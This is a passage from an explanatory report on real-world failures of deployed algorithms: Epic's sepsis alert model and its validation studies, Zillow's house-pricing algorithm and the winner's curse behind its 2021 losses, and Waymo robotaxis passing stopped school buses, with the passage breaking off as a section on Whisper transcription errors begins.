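Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the first Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022 (Becker's, *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). Version 2 uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small flow charts, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can train it on data from their own past patients. Epic also replaced its old definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international definition requiring a suspected infection and new organ damage.

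Many hospitals have been slow to switch to version 2. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

Their study covers 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. Each had tuned version 2 on its own records. To compare them, the researchers set the threshold at each health system to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

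| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Positive predictive value, whole stay | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Positive predictive value, next four hours | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Version 2 beat version 1 at every site. Version 1's performance on the same encounters varied by site, with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84. Version 2 did worst at Michigan and Oregon, large referral hospitals where patients are more complicated and sepsis more often begins after admission. Hospitals need to test the model on their own patients because thresholds varied between sites. At Michigan, a threshold copied from Emory would have missed many more cases.

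The leak also seems to be much smaller. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, version 2's AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues tested it at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts, with the scores hidden from staff. They found little or no drop in AUROC when they counted only scores from before orders for blood cultures and antibiotics. They describe the overall result as no significant loss, which seems too generous, because under the Sepsis-3 definition the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test.

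The four-system study may slightly overstate version 2's performance, because its alerts were live and could prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics. Researchers who apply Sepsis-3 to electronic records use those orders to identify suspected infections, so an alert could help cause a patient to be counted as a sepsis case, and the alert would then count as correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates had not changed since version 2 arrived, which suggests that the effect was small.

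A larger problem is that the study leaves out some patients with sepsis. Epic advises against relying on version 2's scores in the first hour if a blood count isn't available yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that period. This removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If those cases count as missed, the alarm caught about 42% of Michigan's cases instead of 60%.

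### Why most alarms are wrong

About seven in eight of the patients version 2 flagged at Michigan did not develop sepsis, despite the model's seemingly good AUROC of 0.82. The main reason is the low base rate, meaning that sepsis is uncommon among the patients the model checks.

Of 1,000 patients like Michigan's, 41 develop sepsis. With a sensitivity of 0.60, the alarm catches about 25 of them. The other 959 do not develop it, but with a specificity of 0.83 the alarm wrongly flags 17% of them, or 163 people. Staff therefore see 188 flagged patients, of whom 25, or 13%, have sepsis on the way. The general formula is:

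positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

If a fifth of the patients developed sepsis, an alarm with the same sensitivity and specificity would be right 47% of the time. It would need a specificity of about 97.4% to be right half the time at Michigan's actual base rate.

The formula also explains why a better model's alerts are not necessarily more reliable. In the 2021 study, version 1 caught only a third of sepsis cases, compared with 60% for version 2, at about the same specificity (83%). Yet 12% of version 1's alerts were correct, almost the same share as version 2's, because sepsis as that study defined it was more common, at 7% of hospitalizations.

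Because few patients develop sepsis, it is easy to be right about those who trigger no alarm. Across the four systems, 97% to 99% of patients who triggered no alarm did not develop sepsis. At Michigan, 96% of all patients did not develop it, so assuming that every patient was safe would have been right that often without an alarm.

False alarms take up staff time, can lead to unnecessary antibiotics, and make staff more likely to ignore later alerts. STAT reports that version 1 sent so many false alarms that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned the alerts off. Epic argues that older methods produce more false alarms. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the director cites a company analysis in which Epic's model alerted for 27% fewer patients than SIRS, a checklist of common signs of inflammation, while detecting more of the patients with sepsis.

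### One stay, many scores

The 13% figure comes from treating each hospital stay as a single prediction. If the score crosses the threshold at any time before sepsis begins, the alarm counts as correct, even if the sepsis comes a week later. That may be good enough for a watchlist, but a nurse who gets an alert needs to know whether the patient is about to become dangerously ill. When Wong and colleagues judged each prediction separately and counted it as correct only if sepsis followed within four hours, just 2% to 4% of the alarms were correct. Staff would have to respond to 24 alerts at Emory, or 69 at Michigan, to find one such case.

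*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) scored version 2 by hospital stay and by individual prediction on 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine, near Boston. Scored by stay, the model had an AUROC of 0.86, and 14.5% of its alarms were right. Scored by prediction, it had an AUROC of 0.62, and 4% of its alarms were right, or 24 false alarms for each true one.

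Scoring by stay makes the model look more accurate than it is, partly because researchers can choose which scores to count only after they know who fell ill. For each patient with sepsis, the Tufts study used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which left out any earlier false alarms. For each patient without sepsis, it used the highest score of the whole stay. Those stays were short, with a median of 4.7 hours against 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so there was less time for a false alarm.

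The prediction-level AUROC at Tufts is well below the 0.75 to 0.86 that Wong and colleagues found over four hours. Tufts had not tuned the model to its own patients. Its researchers also calculated the AUROC separately for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, which is probably a harder test. Sepsis and high scores are both most common soon after arrival, so pooling all hours can raise a model's AUROC just because it gives new arrivals higher scores.

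Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They think early false alarms muted later alerts that came closer to the onset of sepsis.

### Which patients count as having sepsis

No single test can determine whether a patient has sepsis, so every figure depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues applied three definitions to the same 198,494 encounters and the same scores. Researchers usually use Sepsis-3. American hospitals base their quality reports to the government on SEP-1, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses the Adult Sepsis Event for surveillance.

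| Definition | Cases | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The last two columns use thresholds that balance missed cases against false alarms. AUROC is highest under the SEP-1 definition, but alarms are right less often than under Sepsis-3 because SEP-1 counts fewer than half as many patients as having sepsis. A vendor and a critic could each quote an accurate figure from this study and seem to contradict each other.

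Definitions that depend on doctors' orders can also miss patients whose sepsis doctors never recognised. Under Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues applied it, a patient counts as having sepsis only if somebody ordered a culture and antibiotics. If the alarm caught a case that doctors had missed, the study would record a false alarm. The alarm would matter most for these patients, and the validation studies cannot show how many there are.

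### Whether patients did better

Epic has answered its critics partly by citing patient outcomes. After the 2024 Michigan study, a spokesperson told Becker's (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that organisations had published results for the same model showing 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner, with no increase in antibiotic use.

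The 44% figure comes from a comparison of patients before and after a hospital introduced the alert. Dutta and colleagues consider this comparison prone to bias because it relied on billing codes to identify sepsis and because staff looking for sepsis also find milder cases. Patients with mild sepsis are less likely to die, so the death rate among recorded cases can fall even if the alert prevents no deaths.

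A randomized trial in MetroHealth's emergency department avoids that problem. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that the researchers showed version 1's alerts to the staff treating 285 patients and silenced the alerts for another 313. The first group got antibiotics faster and spent more days alive and out of hospital, according to MetroHealth. The trial was small and limited to one department, where the alerts also went to pharmacists, so the organised response may have helped as much as the prediction did. Kamran and colleagues cite another study, in which the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics.

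The MetroHealth result is still the best evidence in favour of version 1, and it is compatible with Michigan's findings. Even if an alarm gives doctors no new information, it may speed up a treatment they were already considering, especially if it brings in a colleague whose job is to prepare the drug.

Much larger studies support a different system, TREWS. About 2,000 health workers used it in more than 760,000 patient encounters at five Johns Hopkins sites, and Scientific American reports that the results suggest earlier diagnosis and fewer deaths. The 2026 studies of Epic's version 2 measured only its accuracy, and both Wong's and Dutta's teams call for research into how it affects patients.

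## Zillow's algorithm for buying houses

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018 through a service called Zillow Offers. It made owners cash offers, renovated the houses it bought and put them up for sale. Companies that do this are called iBuyers, short for instant buyers. Zillow's algorithm had to estimate both a house's current value and its sale price after renovation. Chief executive Rich Barton announced on Zillow's November 2021 earnings call that the service would close, and told investors that the plan had depended on forecasting prices accurately three to six months ahead.

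Zillow told investors that its experience of valuing homes gave it an advantage. Its best-known product, the Zestimate, is a public estimate of a home's market value. Zillow gives its median error across the country as 1.83% for homes on the market and 7.01% for homes off it, and the figures it gave in early 2022 were about the same. The error is probably lower for listed homes because the asking price already reflects the opinions of the owner and an agent. An iBuyer that approaches owners before they list has no asking price to use, so the off-market figure is closer to its situation. Zillow Offers also employed pricing analysts to check the algorithm's work, which may have reduced its errors. Neither figure measures how accurately anyone can predict a home's price months ahead.

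### The collapse in 2021

Zillow wanted to buy 5,000 homes a month. Its stock of houses grew from $491 million at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion nine months later, according to accounts Zillow filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 in the third quarter of 2021.

On 17 October Bloomberg reported that Zillow would make no new offers for the rest of the year, which the company blamed on a shortage of labour and a backlog of renovations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) recounts that two weeks later Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion, and that it shut its home-buying business the day after that news came out. It still held around 9,800 homes and had contracts for another 8,200, according to RISMedia (2021).

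In its results of 2 November, Zillow (2021) cut the book value of its houses by $304 million because it had paid more for homes that summer than it now expected to sell them for. It forecast a further loss of $240 million to $265 million, mostly on homes it had yet to take over, and said it would lay off a quarter of its staff. Barton said the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* also quotes the company as concluding that the service could make steady profits only at a scale that would tie up too much capital for too little return.

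In a letter to shareholders, Zillow (2022) reported that it sold 8,353 homes in the next quarter, against a forecast of about 5,000, and at higher prices than it had expected. It wrote down only a further $93 million. Even so, it lost an average of $24,738 on each home it sold that quarter, about 6% of the price, before counting interest. The division that contained Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax in 2021.

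### Why owners accept the wrong offers

A pricing model can be right on average and still lose money, because owners choose which offers to accept. Suppose the algorithm's errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 5%. It overvalues half of all houses and undervalues the other half. Suppose also that owners know what their houses are worth and sell only if the offer is higher. The company then buys none of the houses it undervalued and all of those it overvalued. The average of the upper half of a bell curve lies √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations above the centre, so:

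average overpayment = 5% × √(2/π) ≈ 4%

On a $400,000 house, that is $16,000. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who overestimated the prize the most. The problem gets worse when an owner collects offers from several iBuyers and takes the highest.

The obvious defence is to lower every offer, but that works less well than one might hope. The same assumptions give these results:

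| Change to every offer | Owners who accept | Average overpayment |
|---|---|---|
| 5% lower | 16% | 2.6% |
| None | 50% | 4.0% |
| 7% higher | 92% | 7.8% |

If the company cuts its offers by 5%, it loses two-thirds of its purchases and still overpays for the rest, because only owners whose houses it has badly overvalued accept.

Real owners are less shrewd than this. If they are as unsure of the value as the company is, and their errors are independent of its errors, the average overpayment falls to 2.8%. Many will also accept less than the full value for a quick and certain sale. If every owner would give up 5% for that, the company could take 5% off its estimates and still buy half the houses. It would then pay 1% less than they were worth on average, because its estimates for the houses whose owners accepted would still be 4% too high on average. That 1% would have to cover the cost of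 holding and reselling the houses.

The size of the overpayment depends on the model's accuracy. A standard deviation of 5% corresponds to a median error of about 3.4%, which is between the two median errors published for the Zestimate. The higher of these, 7.01% for unlisted homes, implies a standard deviation of about 10%, which would make the overpayment about 8%.

A test on a representative sample of houses would not reveal the problem, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out in such a sample. The offers cause the distribution shift, since owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. To see the loss in advance, Zillow would have had to test the algorithm only on houses whose owners had accepted its offers.

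### Houses that an algorithm can price

Some of an algorithm's errors are not random, because the owner knows things that the data leaves out, such as a dark kitchen or a noisy road. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2022), in *Why is Intermediating Houses So Difficult*, found that a simple formula based on a house's recorded features explained iBuyers' prices well. They infer that fast offers miss features that are hard to put into an algorithm, and that iBuyers therefore suffer from adverse selection, in which the owners of worse houses are the most eager to sell. An inspection could catch some of these faults, but inspections take time, and owners come to an iBuyer for speed. Amit Seru, one of the economists, was not surprised when Zillow gave up, according to Stanford's business school, where two of them work.

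Matvos, Buchak and colleagues (2021) presented the work in November 2021 and listed two difficulties besides adverse selection. A dealer has to close quickly, and a house earns nothing while it stands empty. Buchak and colleagues suggest that cars are easier to trade this way because they are more alike, are easier to price and can be moved to where the buyers are.

Zillow's rivals managed these risks partly by being selective. According to the economists' data, from 2013 to 2018 iBuyers kept to markets where houses sell quickly and pricing models make small errors, and they earned a spread of about 5% between buying and selling. Gregor Matvos told Vanek Smith and Ma, reporters for National Public Radio, that the companies concentrated on places such as Phoenix, Atlanta and Las Vegas, with standardized houses in a fairly narrow price range. Instant buying was therefore possible under some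 conditions, but the data mostly predate Zillow's entry. A spread earned in calmer years on houses that were easy to price and sell is weak evidence that anyone could have earned it on 5,000 houses a month in 2021.

### A market that turned

Selection would have cost Zillow money in any year, but the market in 2021 was unusual. House prices had soared during the pandemic, and a company that buys in such a market has to guess how long the rise will last. It might expect prices to climb by 1.5% a month for the four months it needs to renovate and sell, and build that into its offers. If prices level off the day after it buys, it has overpaid by about 6% on every house, even if it perfectly judged what each one was worth on the day of purchase.

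This kind of market-wide error is more dangerous for a large buyer than errors about individual houses, because it affects every house in the same direction and the loss grows with each purchase. Errors about individual houses partly cancel out over thousands of purchases, but some overpayment remains because sellers are more likely to accept offers that are too high. The renovation backlog increased the danger because Zillow held houses for longer and so had to forecast prices further ahead.

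Ali Wolf, chief economist of the housing research company Zonda, thought that forecasters in general had got it wrong. "COVID broke our models," she said in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*. Zillow's results support her, since the company was too optimistic about prices in the summer and then too pessimistic in November, when it forecast much larger losses on its remaining houses than it went on to make. These errors look more like the result of an inability to predict the market than of a model that always overestimated prices.

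### Did managers raise the offers?

Zillow's shareholders give a different account. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2024), which let them sue as a group, summarises their allegations but does not rule on whether they are true. The shareholders say that by early 2021 Zillow was buying fewer houses than its rivals and started "Project Ketchup" to catch up. Managers began adding "overlays" of as much as 7% to the algorithm's price. Purchases more than doubled in a single quarter. Zillow, they allege, told investors that the growth came from better pricing models and strong demand, and did not mention the overlays.

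The shareholders also allege that the project caused the backlog. Zillow gave contractors smaller jobs at lower rates, and many of them cut back their work for the company or refused new projects. In October, Zillow had blamed the backlog on shortages in the wider economy.

If the allegations are true, managers made the selection problem worse on purpose, or at least without allowing for it. In the worked example, raising every offer by 7% nearly doubles both the number of houses bought and the average overpayment. Zillow's $304 million write-down was about 7.5% of the houses' previous book value, so an extra 7% on every purchase could account for most of it. But 7% was the most that managers allegedly added, and the average may have been much lower.

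In *Reply Brief for Petitioners*, filed with the Supreme Court in August 2026, Zillow's lawyers (2026) did not deny that the company had made manual adjustments. They described the allegation as being that Zillow was adjusting its models by hand to respond better to volatile prices. They argued that the models really had improved, though not by enough to make the business viable, and that Zillow had never promised to predict prices perfectly. The shareholders' case has changed over time. In an earlier complaint, which the law firm Kessler Topaz summarises, they accused Zillow of hiding its trouble with forecasting and blamed the backlog on that trouble and on shortages of labour and supplies.

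Both accounts could be true. An algorithm that learns from past sales tends to lag behind a fast-rising market, so its offers are too low and owners refuse them. Managers can reasonably correct for this by adding a few per cent by hand, but when price growth slows, the addition becomes overpayment. In that case, the algorithm was not good enough for the task, which is a competence failure, and the managers' correction left Zillow with too many expensive houses. The algorithm's prices may instead have been sound until the managers raised them too far. Finding out would require comparing the algorithm's price, the price Zillow paid and the resale price for each house. Without those figures, the evidence does not support the popular claim that the algorithm alone lost Zillow hundreds of millions of dollars.

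A trial might have made those figures public. Shareholders sued on 16 November 2021, after Zillow's shares fell 32% in two days, according to their lawyers, Hagens Berman (2026). An appeals court upheld the order that let them sue as a group, and on 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal, as Wolfe (2026) reported in *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*. Three weeks later, Zillow agreed to settle for $212.5 million, with insurers paying about $48 million of it. Zillow admitted no wrongdoing, and a judge must still approve the settlement, according to Stempel (2026) in *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*. If the judge approves it, no jury will decide whether the algorithm or the managers set the prices too high.

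## Robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has far fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. But in the 2025–26 school year, its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children in Austin and Atlanta, and kept doing so after Waymo installed a fix.

### What a stopped bus requires

When children get on or off an American school bus, the driver turns on flashing red lights and swings out a stop sign. In Texas, traffic in both directions must then stop, unless the bus is on the other side of a divided highway, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). Drivers must stay stopped while the signals are on, even if the road looks empty, whereas at an ordinary stop sign they can stop, look and go on.

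A driverless car's software runs in a rapidly repeating cycle. Perception software turns sensor readings into a list of nearby objects, such as a bus with its stop arm out. Prediction software estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds, and planning software chooses a path and speed accordingly. A waiting car must therefore decide to wait again in each cycle, and a single wrong decision can set it moving.

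Waymo's cars can also send a question to a remote assistant, a person who gives information or advice but does not take over the driving. Waymo classes its system as Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, meaning that it does all the driving within set operating conditions and doesn't rely on a human to take over if something goes wrong.

### From Atlanta to a recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator aboard came out of a side street in Atlanta, to the right of a stopped school bus, and halted. It then passed near students who were getting off as it steered around the bus's front corner, turned left in front of the bus and drove away down its other side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, described the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened its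 investigation on 17 October. The agency thought similar incidents had likely happened before, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

Austin's school district had fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026). No bus driver had reported a Waymo car, and the district found the violations only when the news from Atlanta prompted it to review its recordings, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

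The district's lawyers wrote to Waymo on 20 November. Their letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), reported 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district in writing that software updates were in place. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m.

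Four days later Topka (2025), NHTSA's head of defect investigations, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo did not suspend service. In early December it announced a voluntary recall and said its updated software already handled school buses better than human drivers do, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, but none had to go to a garage because Waymo had already updated their software.

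Waymo had installed that change in stages between 5 and 17 November, so some or all of the cars in the five violations after its letter may still have been running the old software. That weakens the violations as evidence that the fix failed, but they suggest that Waymo reassured the district too early.

Later violations are harder to explain away. On 1 December a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for almost a minute, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. The district then lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers, and the company tested two cars there for four hours. The car park had none of the traffic around a real bus stop, so a good result there would have been weak evidence of how the cars would behave on the street. A district official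 told Ekbatani that "another two or three violations" followed the test.

By mid-January the district's count had reached 24, up five in about eight weeks that included the Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays. The rate per school week had probably fallen from 1.5 to about one.

### Two rules in conflict

Waymo explained the fault in its recall report filed with the regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed the cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A car would stop, or start to stop, for a school bus. The software would then flag the car as possibly blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on to get out of the way while the bus's signals were still on.

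This feature had existed for some time without causing the problem. According to Waymo, the problem began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, in wide use by mid-September, which changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the system sometimes classified its own car as being in the way when the car should have kept waiting. The report does not specify what was wrong with the predictions. The software may have predicted that buses would pull away sooner than they did, so that a car waiting in front of one would seem to be blocking it.

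Faults like this are easy to miss in testing. An engineer could check that the new predictions were more accurate on average, and that cars still made way for buses, without testing the two together beside a school bus with its stop arm extended. After the fix, making way no longer took priority over staying stopped for a school bus.

This was an unusual competence failure. The cars had evidently detected something they should stop for, and they usually did stop, but they misjudged when they could leave. Waymo's engineers had chosen to have the cars make way for buses, and the cars did so at the wrong moment because they had misread the situation. The software was therefore not pursuing the wrong aim, even though the repair changed which of two aims came first.

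The recall report may not account for every incident. A district official in Austin said some cars had not stopped at all. Atlanta's schools told Education Week (2026) they had recorded nine violations since May 2025, so at least one may have come before the August release. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. If several faults lead to the same illegal manoeuvre, repairing one will reduce violations but not end them.

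A worse accident had followed a similar pattern two years earlier. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car struck her and misjudged the type of collision. It then pulled over, which is usually the safe thing to do after a crash, and dragged her along. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) names this crash and the 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car as the two that were enough to shut down driverless programmes.

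### The assistant who answered "No"

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a westbound school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. The street has no divider, so traffic in both directions had to stop. In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used video to reconstruct what happened next.

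An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a prompt to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another human driver went by before the assistant answered "No". The car then passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the driver behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by humans, and none crashed.

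A human fallback is supposed to catch the machine's mistakes, but in this case the robotaxi was behaving correctly when it queried the assistant, whose wrong answer led it to drive past the bus. The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain the assistant's error. A stream of passing cars might have made the bus look inactive, or the video might have been poor.

Asking an assistant carries a risk of its own. If a car waits for as long as it is unsure, then when the bus is loading, an assistant can at best confirm that the car should stay, and a mistake sends the car past the children. Asking is useful when a bus is parked with its lights off and the car is blocking the street for no reason. If most questions come from such cases, "No" will usually be the right answer, and an assistant who has given it many times may be quicker to give it again.

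Even very accurate assistants would make mistakes at this scale. Waymo says that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, according to Education Week. Take 5,000 as an example, and suppose that the cars ask about one in ten and the assistants wrongly wave them on once in 500 questions:

5,000 × 0.1 × 0.002 = 1 violation a week

Those assistants would be right 99.8% of the time, but the fleet would still commit a violation about as often as the Austin cameras recorded one.

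NHTSA had sent Waymo *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) on 3 December, before the incident. The agency asked what part remote assistants played and what criteria they or the software used to decide that a car could proceed past a stopped bus. It also asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped bus, which is needed to calculate a rate of violations.

### A second federal inquiry

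On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, which is an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) puts that at about three-quarters of the cars Waymo owns. The agency did not publish a count of incidents, but wrote that it had identified "a large number of reported incidents", most of which happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix.

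That finding is weaker evidence against the fix than it seems, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, whereas the later incidents could come from almost a year of driving, during which more people were watching for them. If the two periods had produced equal numbers, the monthly rate would have fallen to about a sixth. But the recall was meant to end the behaviour, and a majority is far more than a few remaining cases. The agency has not decided whether the original repair was inadequate or other causes, such as the assistant's answer in January, were responsible, and its query includes finding those causes.

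Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre. This may reflect real improvement, but citations are a narrower measure than the regulator's, since a car can pass a stopped bus without being cited.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

The latest peer-reviewed comparison of crash rates comes from Waymo. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, covers 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025 in the counties that include Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It takes Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and human crashes from 2023 state records. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 86% fewer that set off an airbag, and 90% fewer that caused a serious or fatal injury. The last figure is the least certain, with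 a confidence interval from 78% to 100%, because such crashes are rare.

They added an adjustment for when and where the cars drive. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human drivers crash two to six times as often per mile as average, and taxis often work at night and in dense districts. People who drove the same mix of hours and places as Waymo's cars would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the general population. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 69% to 75%. The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted the work, according to a Waymo statement in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026). The same article includes the objection that Waymo's cars should be compared with newer vehicles that have modern driver-assistance features, which would probably narrow the gap.

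In an outside study, Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, reached a similar result by a different method. They released their paper in July 2026, after submitting it to a journal. Their main difficulty was that driverless companies had to report even trivial scrapes, while human drivers don't report about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless and test vehicles from several companies, and judged that a reasonable person would have called the police in only 22% of them.

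Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of those crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million, 68% below the human rate in the same areas. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers also rear-ended them 40% less often, so the cars were not simply braking in ways that surprised the drivers behind them. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports reductions ranging from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but a rate 4% higher than the human rate in Austin, where the cars drove few miles. The severity judgments are subjective because they rely on short descriptions, and the mileage comes from Waymo. No other company publishes enough mileage data to calculate its crash rate.

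The two studies together are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash much less than human drivers do on city streets, but both left out freeways. On 17 November, KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that California had taken Waymo's cars off its freeways. The company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

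### Safer on average, worse at one duty

None of the 24 violations in Austin appears to have caused a crash, so they don't count towards Waymo's crash rate. The rate does include an accident in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car doing 17 miles an hour braked but hit a nine-year-old who had run out between stopped cars near a school. She had minor injuries, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) divided crashes into 11 groups and found none in which Waymo did significantly worse than people, but these groups also exclude cases where a car passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

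Even if such violations did sometimes end in a crash, the average would barely change. The following figures are invented, except that the human total is close to the one in the IIHS study. They describe a fleet that is five times safer than people in ordinary driving and ten times more dangerous at stopped school buses:

| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Driverless fleet |
|---|---|---|
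| Ordinary driving | 3.999 | 0.800 |
| At stopped school buses | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Total | 4.000 | 0.810 |

The fleet still has 80% fewer crashes overall. In 127 million miles it would have about one crash at a school bus on average, with more than a one-in-four chance of having none. It would therefore take many more miles without such a crash to rule out a tenfold danger at school buses.

Violations are much more common than crashes, so they are a better measure of how well the cars stop for school buses. Drivers illegally pass Austin's buses a little over 7,000 times a year, according to the district official Ekbatani interviewed. Waymo's 24 violations came in about half a school year, when the total would have been around 3,500. Its cars were therefore better than people only if they made up more than about one in 150 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. That seems a lot for one taxi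 company in a large city, but nobody has published the true share. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, gave a rough estimate that the cars were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses. Waymo's claim to be better than people was about its software after the November update, so most of the 24 violations don't test it.

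Human drivers pass stopped school buses for different reasons, such as distraction, haste or ignorance of the law, and a ticket changes the habits of only the driver who gets it. Waymo's cars share software, so one bad release gave them all the same defect. In its recall report, the company estimated that 100% of the 3,067 vehicles had it. Sharing software also let Waymo update the whole fleet in 12 days, faster than any campaign could educate human drivers.

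Frequent updates also weaken the evidence from past driving. Koopman argued that if the school bus failures were new in the autumn of 2025, the earlier miles had been driven by different software and did not predict them. Waymo said in its recall report that the behaviour it described was new. The 127 million miles in the company's crash study were driven on successive software releases, and the fault was present only in the last few weeks of that driving.

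One reader replied to Koopman that a few rare failures may be acceptable in cars that prevent many deaths and injuries overall. That is a reasonable argument, but Waymo had options between running all its cars and running none. It could have stopped service while the school buses were out, as Austin asked, or put safety drivers in the cars. Koopman also suggested using the apps that already track the buses to steer the cars away from them. Stopping service during the hours Austin named would have taken the cars off the road for more than eight hours a day, and some passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who crash more often. Routing the cars around the buses would have kept most of the safety benefit.

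## Medical transcription software that invented sentences

Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in September 2022, sometimes writes sentences that nobody spoke. A doctor who uses software to write up an appointment may have no recording to compare with the text. One company built a medical tool on Whisper and erased the audio, so nobody could check the results against it.

### How a speech recogniser writes text

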